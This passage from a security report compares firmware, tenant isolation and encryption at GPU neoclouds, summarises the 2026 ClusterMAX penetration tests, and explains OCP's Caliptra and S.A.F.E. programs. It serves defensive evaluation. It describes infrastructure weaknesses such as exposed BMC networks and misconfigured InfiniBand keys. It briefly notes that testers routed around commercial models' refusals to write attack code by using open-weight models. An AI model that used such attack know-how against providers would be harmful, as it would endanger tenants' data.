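Software can make up for part of this. The NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo) is an open-source program that manages bare-metal servers with BlueField cards. According to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*, NICo brings the BIOS and BMC firmware to approved versions before a tenant gets a server. It uses the server's TPM to check what the host has booted, and it locks the BIOS settings while the tenant has the machine. Between tenants, it erases the local disks, the host's memory and the GPUs' memory.

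But NICo does most of this through the server's own parts. It sends firmware updates and power commands to the server's BMC, as NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* explains, and gets its list of firmware versions from BMCs. A compromised BMC could give it a false list, as iLOBleed did when it faked upgrades. NVIDIA's *Hardware Prerequisites* also requires a TPM, a BIOS that can refuse control from the host, and drives that reject unsigned or older firmware. A neocloud can buy all of these, but only from the server maker.

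NICo closes the host's internal channel to the BMC where the server supports this, for example with a lockdown setting on Dell machines. Keeping the BMC off the tenant's network depends on the provider's cabling and switches. NVIDIA documents a connection through which the server's BMC can monitor and reset the BlueField card, the reverse of a Nitro server, where the Controller supervises the BMC.

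For reset, NVIDIA's *BlueField Boot Flow Configuration* describes the closest equivalent. A BlueField-3 or later card can make the host wait to load its operating system until the card's software is ready or an administrator's script releases the host. A provider could use this time to check the card and load its network rules. The option is off by default. If the card never responds, the host starts anyway after a timeout of up to 20 minutes per port, so a broken card can't block the server forever.

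The wait also comes too late to protect the host's firmware. The processors are already running the BIOS when the wait begins, unlike on a Nitro server, and the wait happens only if the BIOS runs a small program supplied by the card. An altered BIOS could presumably skip that program and start the operating system immediately.

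## Server hardware and isolation at Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius

CoreWeave uses a card to keep its bare-metal tenants apart on a shared network. Lambda's largest customers get their own network, while Crusoe and Nebius run their tenants in virtual machines. The isolation method probably matters more for the security of model weights than who made the server, because it determines whether the customer or the provider administers the host.

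### Lambda's dedicated clusters

Lambda's Private Cloud gives each customer a single-tenant cluster with dedicated GPU servers, storage, switches and firewalls. The customer has root access to the bare-metal GPU servers. Each cluster has its own management network, which connects the BMCs and DPUs and reaches the main Ethernet network only through a firewall.

Lambda doesn't name a server maker in its security documents, though Supermicro has announced that Lambda uses its Blackwell machines. Lambda also doesn't say which mode its DPUs run in. The mode matters less here than at CoreWeave, because no other customers share the cluster and the DPUs don't have to keep them out.

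Before handing over a cluster, Lambda installs the latest BIOS and BMC firmware it has validated and sets secure BMC passwords. It's less clear who handles later updates. Lambda offers to help update the network equipment, with the customer's approval, but doesn't describe a similar arrangement for BMCs. Customers who choose the lightest support option get only the maintenance they request, so they should follow BMC security advisories themselves.

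Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes much the same design. Neither document mentions secure boot or attestation. Lambda offers other security documents through a portal, some under a non-disclosure agreement, so a serious customer may be able to find out there whether Lambda uses either.

### What a single-tenant cluster protects against

Under single tenancy, no other customer shares the hardware, so none can attack the hypervisor, infer secrets from timing, or exploit a mistake in the network keys that separate tenants. Single tenancy also limits the damage from a compromised BMC. The management network serves one cluster, so an intruder who moves from BMC to BMC should reach only that customer's machines.

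It does nothing to stop an intruder in one part of a cluster from reaching the rest. Lambda gives all GPU servers in a cluster unrestricted access to each other over InfiniBand, which is normal for training. A lab that wants to keep a student's experiment separate from its best model would have to add its own barriers or rent two clusters.

The provider's staff are a separate risk, and Lambda's three support options treat it very differently:

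- With physical-only support, Lambda keeps no logical access after the handover and repairs hardware when the customer files a ticket.
- With managed support, Lambda keeps access that the customer can revoke at any time, and logs what its staff do.
- With managed Kubernetes, Lambda alone has administrative access to the servers, and the customer works through Kubernetes instead of SSH. Lambda's *Managed Kubernetes for Superclusters* (2025) describes this as letting Lambda "take full control of the hardware".

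The first option is the best for protecting weights. It should mean that Lambda's staff can't use the BMCs either, but Lambda doesn't say who holds the BMC passwords after the handover or who runs the management firewall. A customer should settle both points in the contract. Technicians still have physical access to the machines, so Lambda also offers a locked cage in which the customer controls the badge reader and can install its own cameras.

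Firmware is also a risk, because an earlier tenant of the cluster may have tampered with it, or someone may have altered a server before delivery. Lambda wipes the drives to a US government standard at the end of a contract, but it doesn't say whether it also reinstalls the firmware on the BMCs, DPUs and GPUs.

One benefit is easy to overlook. The customer has full control of the firewall between its cluster and the internet, so it can set a strict limit on outgoing traffic without asking Lambda. That limit would not cover a small emergency network that Lambda uses to repair switches and firewalls, which has its own slow internet connection. At 50 Mb/s, say, a terabyte would take

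8 × 10¹² ÷ (5 × 10⁷) = 160,000 seconds,

or nearly two days. Lambda doesn't allow general routing over this link, so a thief would first have to take over a device that connects to it.

Lambda generates a separate storage encryption key for each cluster. By default, it does not encrypt storage traffic inside the cluster and relies on physical isolation to protect it. Lambda suggests that customers with stricter requirements encrypt the data themselves, and they should do so for model checkpoints.

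### Lambda's smaller clusters

Lambda's 1-Click Clusters are only partly single-tenant. Lambda's *Security posture* for this product says each customer gets whole GPU servers and separate physical InfiniBand links. But the head nodes, from which a customer manages its jobs, are virtual machines on shared hardware, and by default they accept SSH connections from the internet. The Ethernet switches and storage system also serve several customers, and software rules keep those customers apart.

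The security of a checkpoint on that storage system therefore depends on Lambda's access rules as well as its encryption. "Single-tenant" in a sales document may refer to a server or a whole cluster, so a buyer should ask which parts the term covers.

### Crusoe's virtual machines

Crusoe buys at least some of its servers from large OEMs. HPE (2023) announced that Crusoe had chosen HPE Cray supercomputers for a new cloud service. Converge Digest's *OCP25* reports that Crusoe's vice president of engineering described using Supermicro machines in 2025.

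Crusoe lists all of its GPU products as virtual machines. The smallest have one GPU, so several customers could share a server. But the H100, H200, B200 and B300 types come only with eight GPUs, so a customer training a large model is unlikely to share a host with another customer.

The isolation comes from KVM and Cloud Hypervisor, an open-source program that runs each virtual machine. Carp (2025), in *How Crusoe was the first to virtualize AMD’s Instinct™ MI 300x GPUs*, explains how Crusoe hands most devices over to the tenant, including the GPUs, local drives and InfiniBand cards:

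1. The host disconnects the device from its ordinary driver and attaches it to VFIO, a Linux driver for passing devices to virtual machines.
2. Cloud Hypervisor connects the device to the tenant's virtual machine.
3. A circuit called the IOMMU restricts the device to memory that belongs to that virtual machine.
4. The tenant's own driver then sends commands to the device directly.

Step 4 leaves the tenant close to the device's firmware, as on AWS's GPU servers, so signature checks by NVIDIA or AMD still matter.

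Carp also says that AMD's MI300X went offline whenever VFIO tried to reset it. The fix required new GPU firmware as well as changes to Crusoe's host software, and took months of work with AMD. Crusoe can choose which firmware versions to install, but it still depends on GPU makers to write the firmware for their chips.

Nanos, Nishball and Patel independently confirm in *Crusoe* that Crusoe uses virtual machines even for NVIDIA's 72-GPU systems. They suspect that Cloud Hypervisor caused some of the driver errors in their tests.

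The main security advantage of Crusoe's virtual machines over bare metal is that the tenant is not the host's administrator. The tenant should have no path to the host's internal channel to the BMC, unless Crusoe passes that device through, so the provider's firmware is better protected from tenants. The disadvantage is that Crusoe's staff or tools may have administrator access to the host, which could let them read the virtual machine's memory. With bare metal, such as Lambda's physical-only plan, a lab administers the host itself, which better protects its weights from the provider.

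### BlueField at Crusoe

Crusoe (2025) says it uses BlueField-3 cards and is adding BlueField-4 to provide "zero-trust isolation between virtual instances". That phrase doesn't establish that the cards run in NVIDIA's zero-trust mode, since companies use "zero trust" for many kinds of security design.

*From the rack to ready* (Akesson and Panchasara, 2026) lists the BlueField-3 firmware update as "in-band", which normally means that the host installs it. The host can't do that in zero-trust mode, so the cards probably accept firmware from the host at least while Crusoe prepares a server, though Crusoe may lock them afterwards. Zero-trust mode is less urgent here than on bare metal because Crusoe administers the host, but it would matter if a tenant broke out of its virtual machine.

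### How Crusoe sets firmware versions

Akesson and Panchasara give the fullest account of firmware management from any of the three companies. For each kind of server, Crusoe keeps a file, called a manifest, that lists the approved firmware versions and BIOS settings. Its Provisioner software then works through these stages:

1. The BMC starts the server from the network, in a temporary operating system that runs only in memory.
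2. Provisioner updates the BMC, the BIOS and the controller on NVIDIA's GPU board, sending the files through the BMC.
3. The temporary system updates the network cards, BlueField cards and drives.
4. It erases the local drives by destroying their encryption keys.
5. Provisioner installs the host's operating system and restarts the server from disk.

This makes servers much less likely to run firmware with a known flaw and reduces the need for staff to work on individual machines. Crusoe's previous system succeeded about 30% of the time, while Provisioner prepared 730 of 741 servers in a recent B200 deployment.

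But Provisioner compares version numbers, which is not attestation. It skips any part that already reports the right version, so altered firmware that reports the expected number could stay in place. A full update takes about 78 minutes, compared with a median of under 20 when all the versions match, so reinstalling everything regardless of version would add about an hour per server. That is a modest delay for a machine about to hold a frontier model. Even then, a compromised BMC could fake its own update, as iLOBleed did.

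Akesson and Panchasara list erasing among the stages that Provisioner skips when the firmware is current, but they also write that the operating system goes onto an erased disk. This discrepancy may not matter, because Crusoe says separately that it erases a virtual machine's local drives when the customer deletes the machine. A customer could reasonably ask for confirmation.

Crusoe starts checking servers before Provisioner runs. *Before first boot* (Akesson, Zhang and Cruz-Albrecht, 2026) describes a system that compares each new server's parts and cabling with Crusoe's records. This should catch a missing part or a cable in the wrong port, but, as with NVIDIA's NICo, the list of parts comes from the BMC itself. The servers arrive with BMC passwords from the vendor, and Akesson and colleagues don't say whether Crusoe replaces them.

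They don't describe secure boot or a root of trust either. In mid-2026 Crusoe was advertising for a *Principal Infrastructure Security Engineer* to work on both BMC hardening and "establishing verifiable roots-of-trust". The advertisement shows that Crusoe considers this work important, but it isn't evidence that Crusoe had nothing in place.

### Encryption keys at Crusoe

Crusoe's networked disks have weaker protection than its self-encrypting local drives. All customers of a storage cluster share a pool of encryption keys, and Crusoe can't yet erase one customer's deleted disk by destroying its key. Crusoe also says data on its shared file systems travels over the network unencrypted. A lab that stores checkpoints there should encrypt them first with its own key.

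Since August 2026, Crusoe has also let customers keep a master key in their own AWS account. *Customer-Managed Keys for AWS KMS on Crusoe Cloud* (Kannan, Jensen and Liang, 2026) explains that Crusoe must then ask AWS to encrypt or decrypt each data key, much as AWS's own encrypted volumes do. The customer grants permission for these requests and can withdraw it at once.

Each request also appears in the customer's own AWS log, which Crusoe's staff can't edit. That log is better evidence than one from the provider, though it records only use of the key, not what happens to the data afterwards. Kannan and colleagues don't say which kinds of disk the feature covers, or where Crusoe holds the decrypted data key. On AWS, the decrypted key stays inside a Nitro card.

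### Nebius's own servers

Not every neocloud runs only off-the-shelf machines. Nebius designs servers and racks, including mechanical parts and electronics, according to its *Designing hardware for hosting AI-tailored GPUs*. In its H100-generation training server, NVIDIA supplies the board that holds the eight GPUs, and Nebius designed that board's connection to the motherboard. A second Nebius design holds up to four plug-in GPUs for inference.

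Nebius also uses some standard servers. When the company wrote that account, it was building an H100 cluster from them while it developed its own eight-GPU design. Customers may want to ask whether they will get standard or custom servers.

The advantages Nebius advertises are in cooling and energy use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the servers have separate airflow for the main processors and GPUs, and use up to 23% less energy at full load. The racks follow Open Compute Project designs, but the servers don't necessarily have the root of trust described in that group's security specifications.

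Nebius doesn't discuss BMC firmware or a root of trust in its account of the hardware. SiliconANGLE mentions Nebius's own version of PID algorithms, a standard kind of feedback control, which is an indirect sign that Nebius may write some low-level code. If these algorithms control the fans, they may well run on the BMC, which usually controls them. But changing a fan program wouldn't mean that Nebius controls the BMC's signing keys or checks its firmware from a separate chip.

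Designing the electronics gives Nebius options that a buyer of finished servers lacks. It could put a security chip between the flash and the processors, as Google does with Titan, and it should have drawings to inspect its boards against. A customer would need to ask Nebius whether it does either, and could start with the company's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, where cloud providers answer a standard security questionnaire (Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Nebius B.V*).

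### Virtual machines at Nebius

SemiAnalysis reports that Nebius runs customers' work in virtual machines even when one customer rents all eight GPUs in a server. Nebius uses KubeVirt, which manages virtual machines through Kubernetes. Customers can access their own Kubernetes clusters, but only Nebius can access the second cluster that manages them. This should keep customers away from the host's firmware, much as at Crusoe. It also makes the second cluster a valuable target, because an intruder who controlled it could probably control the machines beneath it.

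Nebius' *Security you can rely on* says that the company separates customers' traffic on InfiniBand. In 2024, Nebius wrote that its earlier platform ran security-critical services on hosts with no customers, while other administrative work sometimes shared a host with customers' virtual machines.

For stored data, Nebius says that it encrypts disks, shared file systems and storage buckets.

### What the three companies document

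| | Lambda | Crusoe | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Unnamed in its security documents; Supermicro has announced Lambda as a user | HPE and Supermicro, among possible others | Own designs with NVIDIA's GPU boards; also some standard servers |
| BMC and host firmware | Lambda installs validated versions before handover; later BMC updates unclear | Crusoe sets versions from a manifest | No details in its hardware account |
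| Tenant separation | Whole cluster, or whole GPU servers with shared storage | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| DPU and mode | Has DPUs; no mode given | BlueField-3, adding BlueField-4; no mode given | No DPU mentioned in its hardware account |
| Secure boot and attestation | No mention in its security documents | Version checks, but no description of either | No mention in its hardware account |
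| Storage encryption keys | One key per dedicated cluster | Pooled keys for networked disks; optional master key in the customer's AWS account | Encrypts stored data |

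## The 2026 ClusterMAX security tests of neoclouds

A provider can make mistakes when building its clusters, so they may not work as its documents describe. The best outside evidence of such mistakes comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that publishes the ClusterMAX reviews of GPU clouds. In the firm's latest tests, Nanos and colleagues found BMC networks that tenants could reach and clusters where one customer could see other customers' machines. Most of the hardware and network faults they describe were configuration mistakes, which a provider can fix without a custom chip.

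### How the testers worked

Between April and July 2026, 25 providers gave SemiAnalysis access to 32 clusters for extensive testing. The testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. They also interviewed providers and their customers about things a tenant can't see, such as how the provider manages firmware.

Part of the testing used cmax, a program that compares the versions of the software, drivers and firmware on a rented machine with the minimum safe versions in their makers' security bulletins. Any customer can run it in a few minutes.

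The testers used only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They used AI models to help, but commercial models often refused to write attack code, so the testers wrote most of it by hand or with open-weight models. An intelligence agency would also have unpublished flaws, so passing these tests is fairly weak evidence that a neocloud could keep one out.

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. No deadline expired. In each case, either the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves, so the testers did not verify every fix. When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis told the provider's customers and investors.

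The exposed information belonged to banks, telecom companies, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. Much of it was metadata, such as the names of machines and projects, and the testers don't report copying anyone's model weights. They also found outdated components, dashboard keys with excessive permissions and containers they could break out of in software that tenants share. At one provider, they combined several such faults to take over a second test tenant from the first.

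### Open BMC networks

The testers list BMC networks among the ways they saw information about other tenants. They don't say how many providers had left one open, and they don't report taking over a BMC. But an attacker on such a network could try the login bypasses and password guessing that work against many BMCs.

Nitro's Controller would have prevented this, but so would the dedicated, firewalled management network that NVIDIA recommends.

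The protection fails more easily on a commodity server, where one wrong cable or switch rule can expose a BMC. Nobody may notice, because the tenant's work will still run normally. A provider should therefore try to reach its own BMCs from a tenant's server after every network change. The test takes little effort, and running it regularly would probably have let providers find the open networks before SemiAnalysis did.

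### How InfiniBand partition keys work

Many GPU clusters use InfiniBand for the backend network. It supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving its main processors. This speeds up training but makes separation between tenants especially important.

InfiniBand separates tenants with partitions, which are similar to VLANs on Ethernet. According to Oracle, every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key, that identifies its partition. One bit records the type of membership and the other 15 give the partition's number, so there are

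2¹⁵ = 32,768

possible numbers, a few of which are reserved. A central program called the subnet manager gives each network port a list of the keys it may use. A port drops any packet whose key doesn't match its list.

A full member of a partition can communicate with every other member, while a limited member can communicate only with full members. A new network starts with a default partition that includes every machine, so NVIDIA advises providers to create a separate partition for each tenant and to make the tenants' machines only limited members of the default one. Those machines can then reach the management software, which is a full member, but can't use the default partition to reach each other.

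Other keys protect the management functions. The M_Key stops an unauthorised machine from changing a device's settings, and the SA_Key protects sensitive operations in the subnet administrator, which keeps records of everything on the network. None of these keys encrypts anything, and NVIDIA compares them all to access tokens.

### The 532 endpoints and the 80 nodes

At one provider, the testers' machines had their own partition key, but the default key was still active with full membership, and the SA_Key was also misconfigured. A standard diagnostic command that queries the subnet administrator returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and the names revealed other customers and the provider's internal partitions. The testers went no further and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key.

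At a second provider, the one with the shared root key, the testers' four servers were correctly full members of an isolated partition, but they were also full members of the default partition. The testers could find 80 nodes on the network, although their own four servers couldn't ping each other over InfiniBand. The provider also hadn't set an M_Key, so a tenant with root access might have been able to change settings on other devices.

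The second provider would soon have noticed the problem, since a customer can't train a model on servers that can't communicate. The first provider had no such warning, because its cluster could have passed every performance test while exposing its customers' names.

A shared partition gives an attacker a direct connection to other tenants' machines on the network that links their GPUs, so the fault is more serious than a leaked customer list. RDMA protects each region of those machines' memory with additional keys, so to read it the attacker would still need the right key or a flaw in the software that handles the keys.

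Nitro cards would have prevented these mistakes because they carry AWS's GPU traffic without InfiniBand keys, though AWS still has to give each card the right rules. Google's own cards would have helped less because they don't carry the traffic between GPUs.

Correct keys would have stopped what the testers did, and setting them has become easier. NVIDIA now offers ready-made security profiles, including two for multi-tenant bare-metal clouds, and says they cut the work from hours or days to minutes. However, keys may not be enough against a more capable tenant. Oracle, which also relies on partitions to separate bare-metal customers, says it had little practical guidance and had to add controls that could withstand tenants with root access. A small neocloud is unlikely to do that much engineering, so its security will depend on the quality of NVIDIA's profiles.

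### Other network and host findings

The table covers the remaining faults in the same way.

| Fault | Would custom hardware have prevented it? | What would fix it without custom hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend network with no separate virtual network for each tenant | Yes, if every server has a card that enforces the provider's rules | VLANs or VXLANs, in the switches or on BlueField cards |
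| Tenants could reach storage through the physical network beneath their virtual ones | Probably, since a card can block that network | Switch rules that keep tenants off the physical network |
| Storage servers that did not enforce access rules on volumes | No, the mistake is in the storage system's permissions | Correct permissions, and encryption with the customer's own key |
| Open management path from the host to a BlueField card | Yes on Nitro, where the host can't rewrite the cards' firmware | Zero-trust mode |
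| One provider key with root access to every host | Not by itself; AWS also had to remove logins | Short-lived credentials, separate for each tenant |

Nanos and colleagues consider a design bad if a single mistake, such as a wrong setting or an unpatched flaw, immediately exposes one tenant to another. By that standard, a custom card helps mainly by adding a layer between the mistake and the customer's data. Neoclouds can add layers too, for example by enforcing the same rule in both the switch and the BlueField card, but they have to set up and maintain each one.

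### Azure's outdated drivers

Microsoft has Cerberus and Azure Boost, but Azure failed some of the testers' version checks. Its NVIDIA driver was older than the minimum safe version in the environments they tested. Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks on two container tools. Azure also passed four checks that an unnamed provider with a Bronze rating failed, including one on ConnectX network card firmware.

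Offload cards can't prevent this kind of fault, because the GPU driver runs in the same operating system as the tenant's work. A flaw in the driver could help an intruder who is already on the machine gain more control of it. A lab that supplies its own operating system can update the driver itself, but a customer of a managed service has to wait for the provider. The result counts against Azure's patching but is little evidence about the security of its firmware or hypervisor.

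Many neoclouds have worse patching habits. Only a handful of those tested automatically monitored security bulletins, and most of the others patched monthly or less often. They could improve cheaply by joining an NVIDIA programme that warns members about flaws before they become public. SemiAnalysis reports that Vultr joined it after an earlier review. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Azure and Google pay six-figure sums for reports of the most serious flaws.

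### The ClusterMAX 3.0 ratings

SemiAnalysis published its full ratings on 23 September. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers and rated only 19 Bronze or better. Nebius joined CoreWeave in the top tier, Platinum, and Google joined Oracle in Gold. Azure fell to Silver and Crusoe to Bronze, while Lambda stayed in Silver.

SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists security as one of ten criteria, along with price, storage, reliability and others, and rates each provider relative to its competitors. A high rating is therefore not strong evidence that a neocloud can match the security of companies with their own chips. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave (NASDAQ* (Scott, 2026) attributes Nebius's promotion largely to a reliability test, in which testers triggered a fault in a rack of NVIDIA chips and Nebius's system restored the affected server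 in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help.

ClusterMAX also rates managed clusters, and it is written mainly for start-up founders who have never run a large fleet of servers. A frontier lab that rents bare metal and runs its own software is buying something different. Crusoe's Bronze rating is therefore not evidence that its virtual machines leak, and CoreWeave's Platinum rating doesn't show which mode its BlueField cards use.

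Some large customers share SemiAnalysis's low opinion of neocloud security. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to isolate tenants, and that he had evaluated several and would trust only one with customers' work. Prior (2026) infers in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* that he meant Nebius, because Databricks chose its platform. Wendell gave no technical details, so his comments are useful mainly as a second opinion.

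### Replies from providers and suppliers

One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about the endpoints its testers had seen, because it could damage the brand. The team also said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025, in effect conceding that the fault was real. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected the date of the test to November. The timing means that at least one of the two InfiniBand cases probably came from an earlier round of tests, not from April to July 2026.

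The company behind vCluster, the Kubernetes software involved in the takeover of the test tenant, also replied, in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It blames the provider for sharing servers between tenants against the company's recommendations. Nanos and colleagues say the same.

### Limits of the sample

The security article names almost none of the vulnerable providers, so a customer can't use it to avoid them. Earlier reviews by Nanos, Nishball and Patel name two. *FPT CLOUD* reports wrong partition and SA keys at the Vietnamese company FPT, and *Radiant/Ori* reports the same faults at Ori. Neither review links FPT or Ori to the 532 endpoints.

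Nanos and colleagues also don't say how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so the claim in their title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, is hard to check. The providers were not a random sample. A company that lends a cluster to a reviewer has reason to prepare it carefully, which would make the results look better than usual. On the other hand, the provider of the cluster with the 80 visible nodes said it was unfinished, and a paying customer might have received a finished one. The tests also can't show how well a neocloud protects the dedicated clusters it builds for its largest customers.

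SemiAnalysis has commercial interests in the industry it rates. It sells research on AI data centres and GPU clouds, and its founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in the neocloud Fluidstack, as Scott notes. It has also organised an event with vCluster, whose product is named in the ClusterMAX criteria, according to vCluster's *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*. These ties are a reason for caution about the rankings, but they matter less for the InfiniBand findings, which include the exact keys and commands, so the providers could easily have refuted them if they were wrong.

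The tests are least informative about hyperscalers. From a rented server, a tester can check driver versions and look for open networks, but can't inspect a Nitro card, Google's Titan or the code that controls them. Testers found the neocloud faults partly because tenants could reach the neoclouds' management systems. Keeping such systems out of tenants' reach counts in the hyperscalers' favour, but a serious flaw deeper in their systems would not have shown up in these tests.

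## Open Compute Project security programs for smaller operators

Most neoclouds, like their customers, can't inspect the firmware inside a GPU or a drive, because device makers keep that code secret and have little reason to show it to a small buyer. The Open Compute Project (OCP) offers a partial solution. Facebook founded it in 2011 to share its data-centre designs, and it now brings together hyperscalers, equipment makers and corporate buyers.

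Through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a company that designs no chips can buy parts built to specifications that the largest buyers helped write. But most OCP labels have little to do with security. According to Open Compute Project's *Products & Chiplets*, an "OCP Accepted" product follows an approved specification and has open design files, while an "OCP Inspired" product meets at least three of the group's general aims, such as efficiency and openness. Two other programs deal with firmware directly. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust inside chips, and S.A.F.E. is a scheme for independent firmware reviews.

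### Caliptra

Caliptra is a small circuit that a manufacturer builds into a processor, GPU or other chip, where it is much harder to tamper with than a separate chip like Titan or Cerberus. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and NVIDIA joined later, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*.

The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, maintains Caliptra's circuit design and firmware. It expects chip makers to use both without changes, so anyone can look for flaws in what they build. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra under the S.A.F.E. program.

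The CHIPS Alliance leaves the rest of the chip to the manufacturer, who also decides how to connect Caliptra to other circuits, protect it physically and test it in the factory. Two chips with the same version of Caliptra can therefore differ in security.

### From a device secret to an identity

Caliptra uses a standard method called DICE, in which a chip's keys depend on both a secret inside it and the firmware it starts. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes the process, which goes roughly as follows:

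1. In the factory, the manufacturer burns an encrypted random secret into the chip's fuses. It also signs a certificate for a public key that Caliptra derives from the secret. This is the chip's birth identity.
2. At each power-on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret, derives the birth identity again and erases the decrypted copy. Software never sees it.
3. Caliptra mixes in random values that the owner can burn into the chip after delivery. This produces a second identity, which the first one vouches for.
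4. Caliptra fingerprints the first piece of its firmware and mixes the result, along with the chip's debug settings, into the chain. It derives a new key and issues a certificate that lists these measurements.
5. The first piece of firmware does the same for Caliptra's main firmware.

Write *c*₀ for the secret value after step 3, *h*₁ for the measurements in step 4 and *h*₂ for those in step 5. Then

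*c*₁ = *f*(*c*₀, *h*₁) and *c*₂ = *f*(*c*₁, *h*₂),

where *f* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. Any change to the firmware changes *h*₁ or *h*₂, and with it the keys. Altered firmware therefore can't sign a statement as if it were the genuine version.

Step 3 helps a buyer who worries about tampering before delivery. A thief who copied the factory secret could imitate the chip's birth identity, but would not know the value the owner added later. The owner must register the new identity over a connection the thief can't intercept, or the thief could substitute a false one. Step 3 is optional, and each chip has only two permanent slots for owners' values, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

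### Verifying a chip

Suppose version B of Caliptra's firmware has a serious flaw, and an operator wants to know whether a chip has run that version since the last power-on. Checking the current version isn't enough, because Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart. A chip that now runs version C may have updated directly from A, or it may have run B in between, when an attacker could have interfered with it.

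Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative fingerprint. Each time it loads firmware with measurement *m*, it replaces the old value *r* with

hash(*r*, *m*).

Firmware can add to this value but can't set it back, so A→B→C and A→C give different results. The operator can check a chip in six steps:

1. It sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip returns its certificates, a log of the firmware it has run, and the random number signed with the last key in the chain.
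3. The operator checks that the certificates lead back to an identity it trusts, either the manufacturer's or one it registered itself.
4. It compares the measurements in the certificates with a list of approved values.
5. It repeats the hashing for each entry in the log and compares the result with the cumulative fingerprint in the certificates. If someone has deleted version B from the log, the two won't match.
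6. It checks the signature on the random number, which rules out an old recording.

Caliptra gives the makers of GPUs and network cards a common way to provide the proof that Bolted lacked in 2019.

Caliptra can also report on the rest of the chip's firmware, but this evidence is weaker. In the original design, each stage of that firmware measures the next and sends the result to Caliptra, so a compromised early stage could send a false measurement. The CHIPS Alliance lists this threat without naming a countermeasure.

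### What version 2 adds

Caliptra 1 can record a chip's other firmware, but it relies on the rest of the chip to block bad code. Version 2 keeps this "passive" mode and adds a "subsystem" mode, in which Caliptra checks the chip's other firmware and authorises it to run. Version 2 also adds recovery functions and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) released in October, supports key management for encrypted drives. A buyer should ask which mode a chip uses, since "Caliptra 2" could mean either.

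Caliptra's firmware also carries two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the owner. If the chip's fuses contain a fingerprint of the owner's key, Caliptra rejects firmware without the owner's signature. A neocloud could use this to block even genuine updates until it had tested them. But it couldn't install its own fix for a flaw, because that would need the manufacturer's signature too.

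Caliptra can reject old firmware by comparing the firmware's security version with a counter in the chip's fuses. Manufacturers can turn this protection off if they handle old versions another way, so a buyer should ask whether it is on.

### Which chips include Caliptra

Public evidence rarely identifies the exact part and version.

| Part | Evidence as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Main processors | AMD has integrated Caliptra 1 into products that the CHIPS Alliance does not name |
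| BMC and server-control chips | ASPEED and Axiado have integrated Caliptra 1, also without product names |
| GPUs and DPUs | NVIDIA helps develop Caliptra, but this doesn't show that a particular GPU or BlueField card contains it |
| Drives | ScaleFlux lists Caliptra 2.0 compliance for its FC6116 drive controller, with samples due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The first two rows come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024), and the last from StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026). Google Cloud describes Caliptra as building trust in the firmware of processors, GPUs and TPUs, but doesn't list the models that have it. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports an "enhanced root of trust" in AMD's new server processor but doesn't mention Caliptra, so the feature may not be Caliptra.

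A neocloud should ask each supplier for the exact part, the Caliptra version and a sample set of certificates. It can also ask whether the chip has had a Caliptra trademark audit, a check that approved security companies perform on chips that use the design.

### How S.A.F.E. reviews work

Hyperscalers have long been able to demand that device makers open their firmware to review. In IOActive (2023), a former Microsoft cloud security chief recalls that Azure would buy only devices with "clean" security reports. But Microsoft has acknowledged that such results usually stayed with individual data-centre companies. A smaller buyer of the same device might never see them.

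The Open Compute Project (OCP) launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program in October 2023 with support from Google and Microsoft. Under the program, a device maker hires one approved reviewer and can publish the result for every customer. The first reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, according to OCP. Keysight and ivision have since joined them.

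The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets the rules for reviewers. A committee judges applicants mainly on sample reports and puts new reviewers on a year's probation. A reviewer must not be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits. However, the device maker usually chooses the reviewer and presumably pays for the work, which may favour lenient reviewers. The committee can suspend a reviewer whose work it no longer trusts.

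There are three levels of review, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 covers source code and design. The reviewer looks for hidden passwords, leftover debugging functions and ways around firmware checks. Supermicro's faulty update check was this kind of problem.
- Scope 2 covers the boundaries between components, as well as attestation and encrypted connections.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that it skips a security check.

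Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) give examples from their own reviews in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. In one device, the boundary between the main system and a new protected environment was unclear enough that one could attack the other. In another, they quickly showed that a physical attack on secure boot was plausible.

A S.A.F.E. review establishes only that a qualified reviewer examined the device and reported the problems; it doesn't pass or fail the device. In January 2026 OCP added S.O.L.I.D., a set of requirements for each type of device. Among the requirements, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, are that servers have a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra, and that all firmware resist a return to older versions. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer explains whether it is still secure. A neocloud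 can copy these requirements into its purchase contracts instead of writing its own.

### Checking a server against a report

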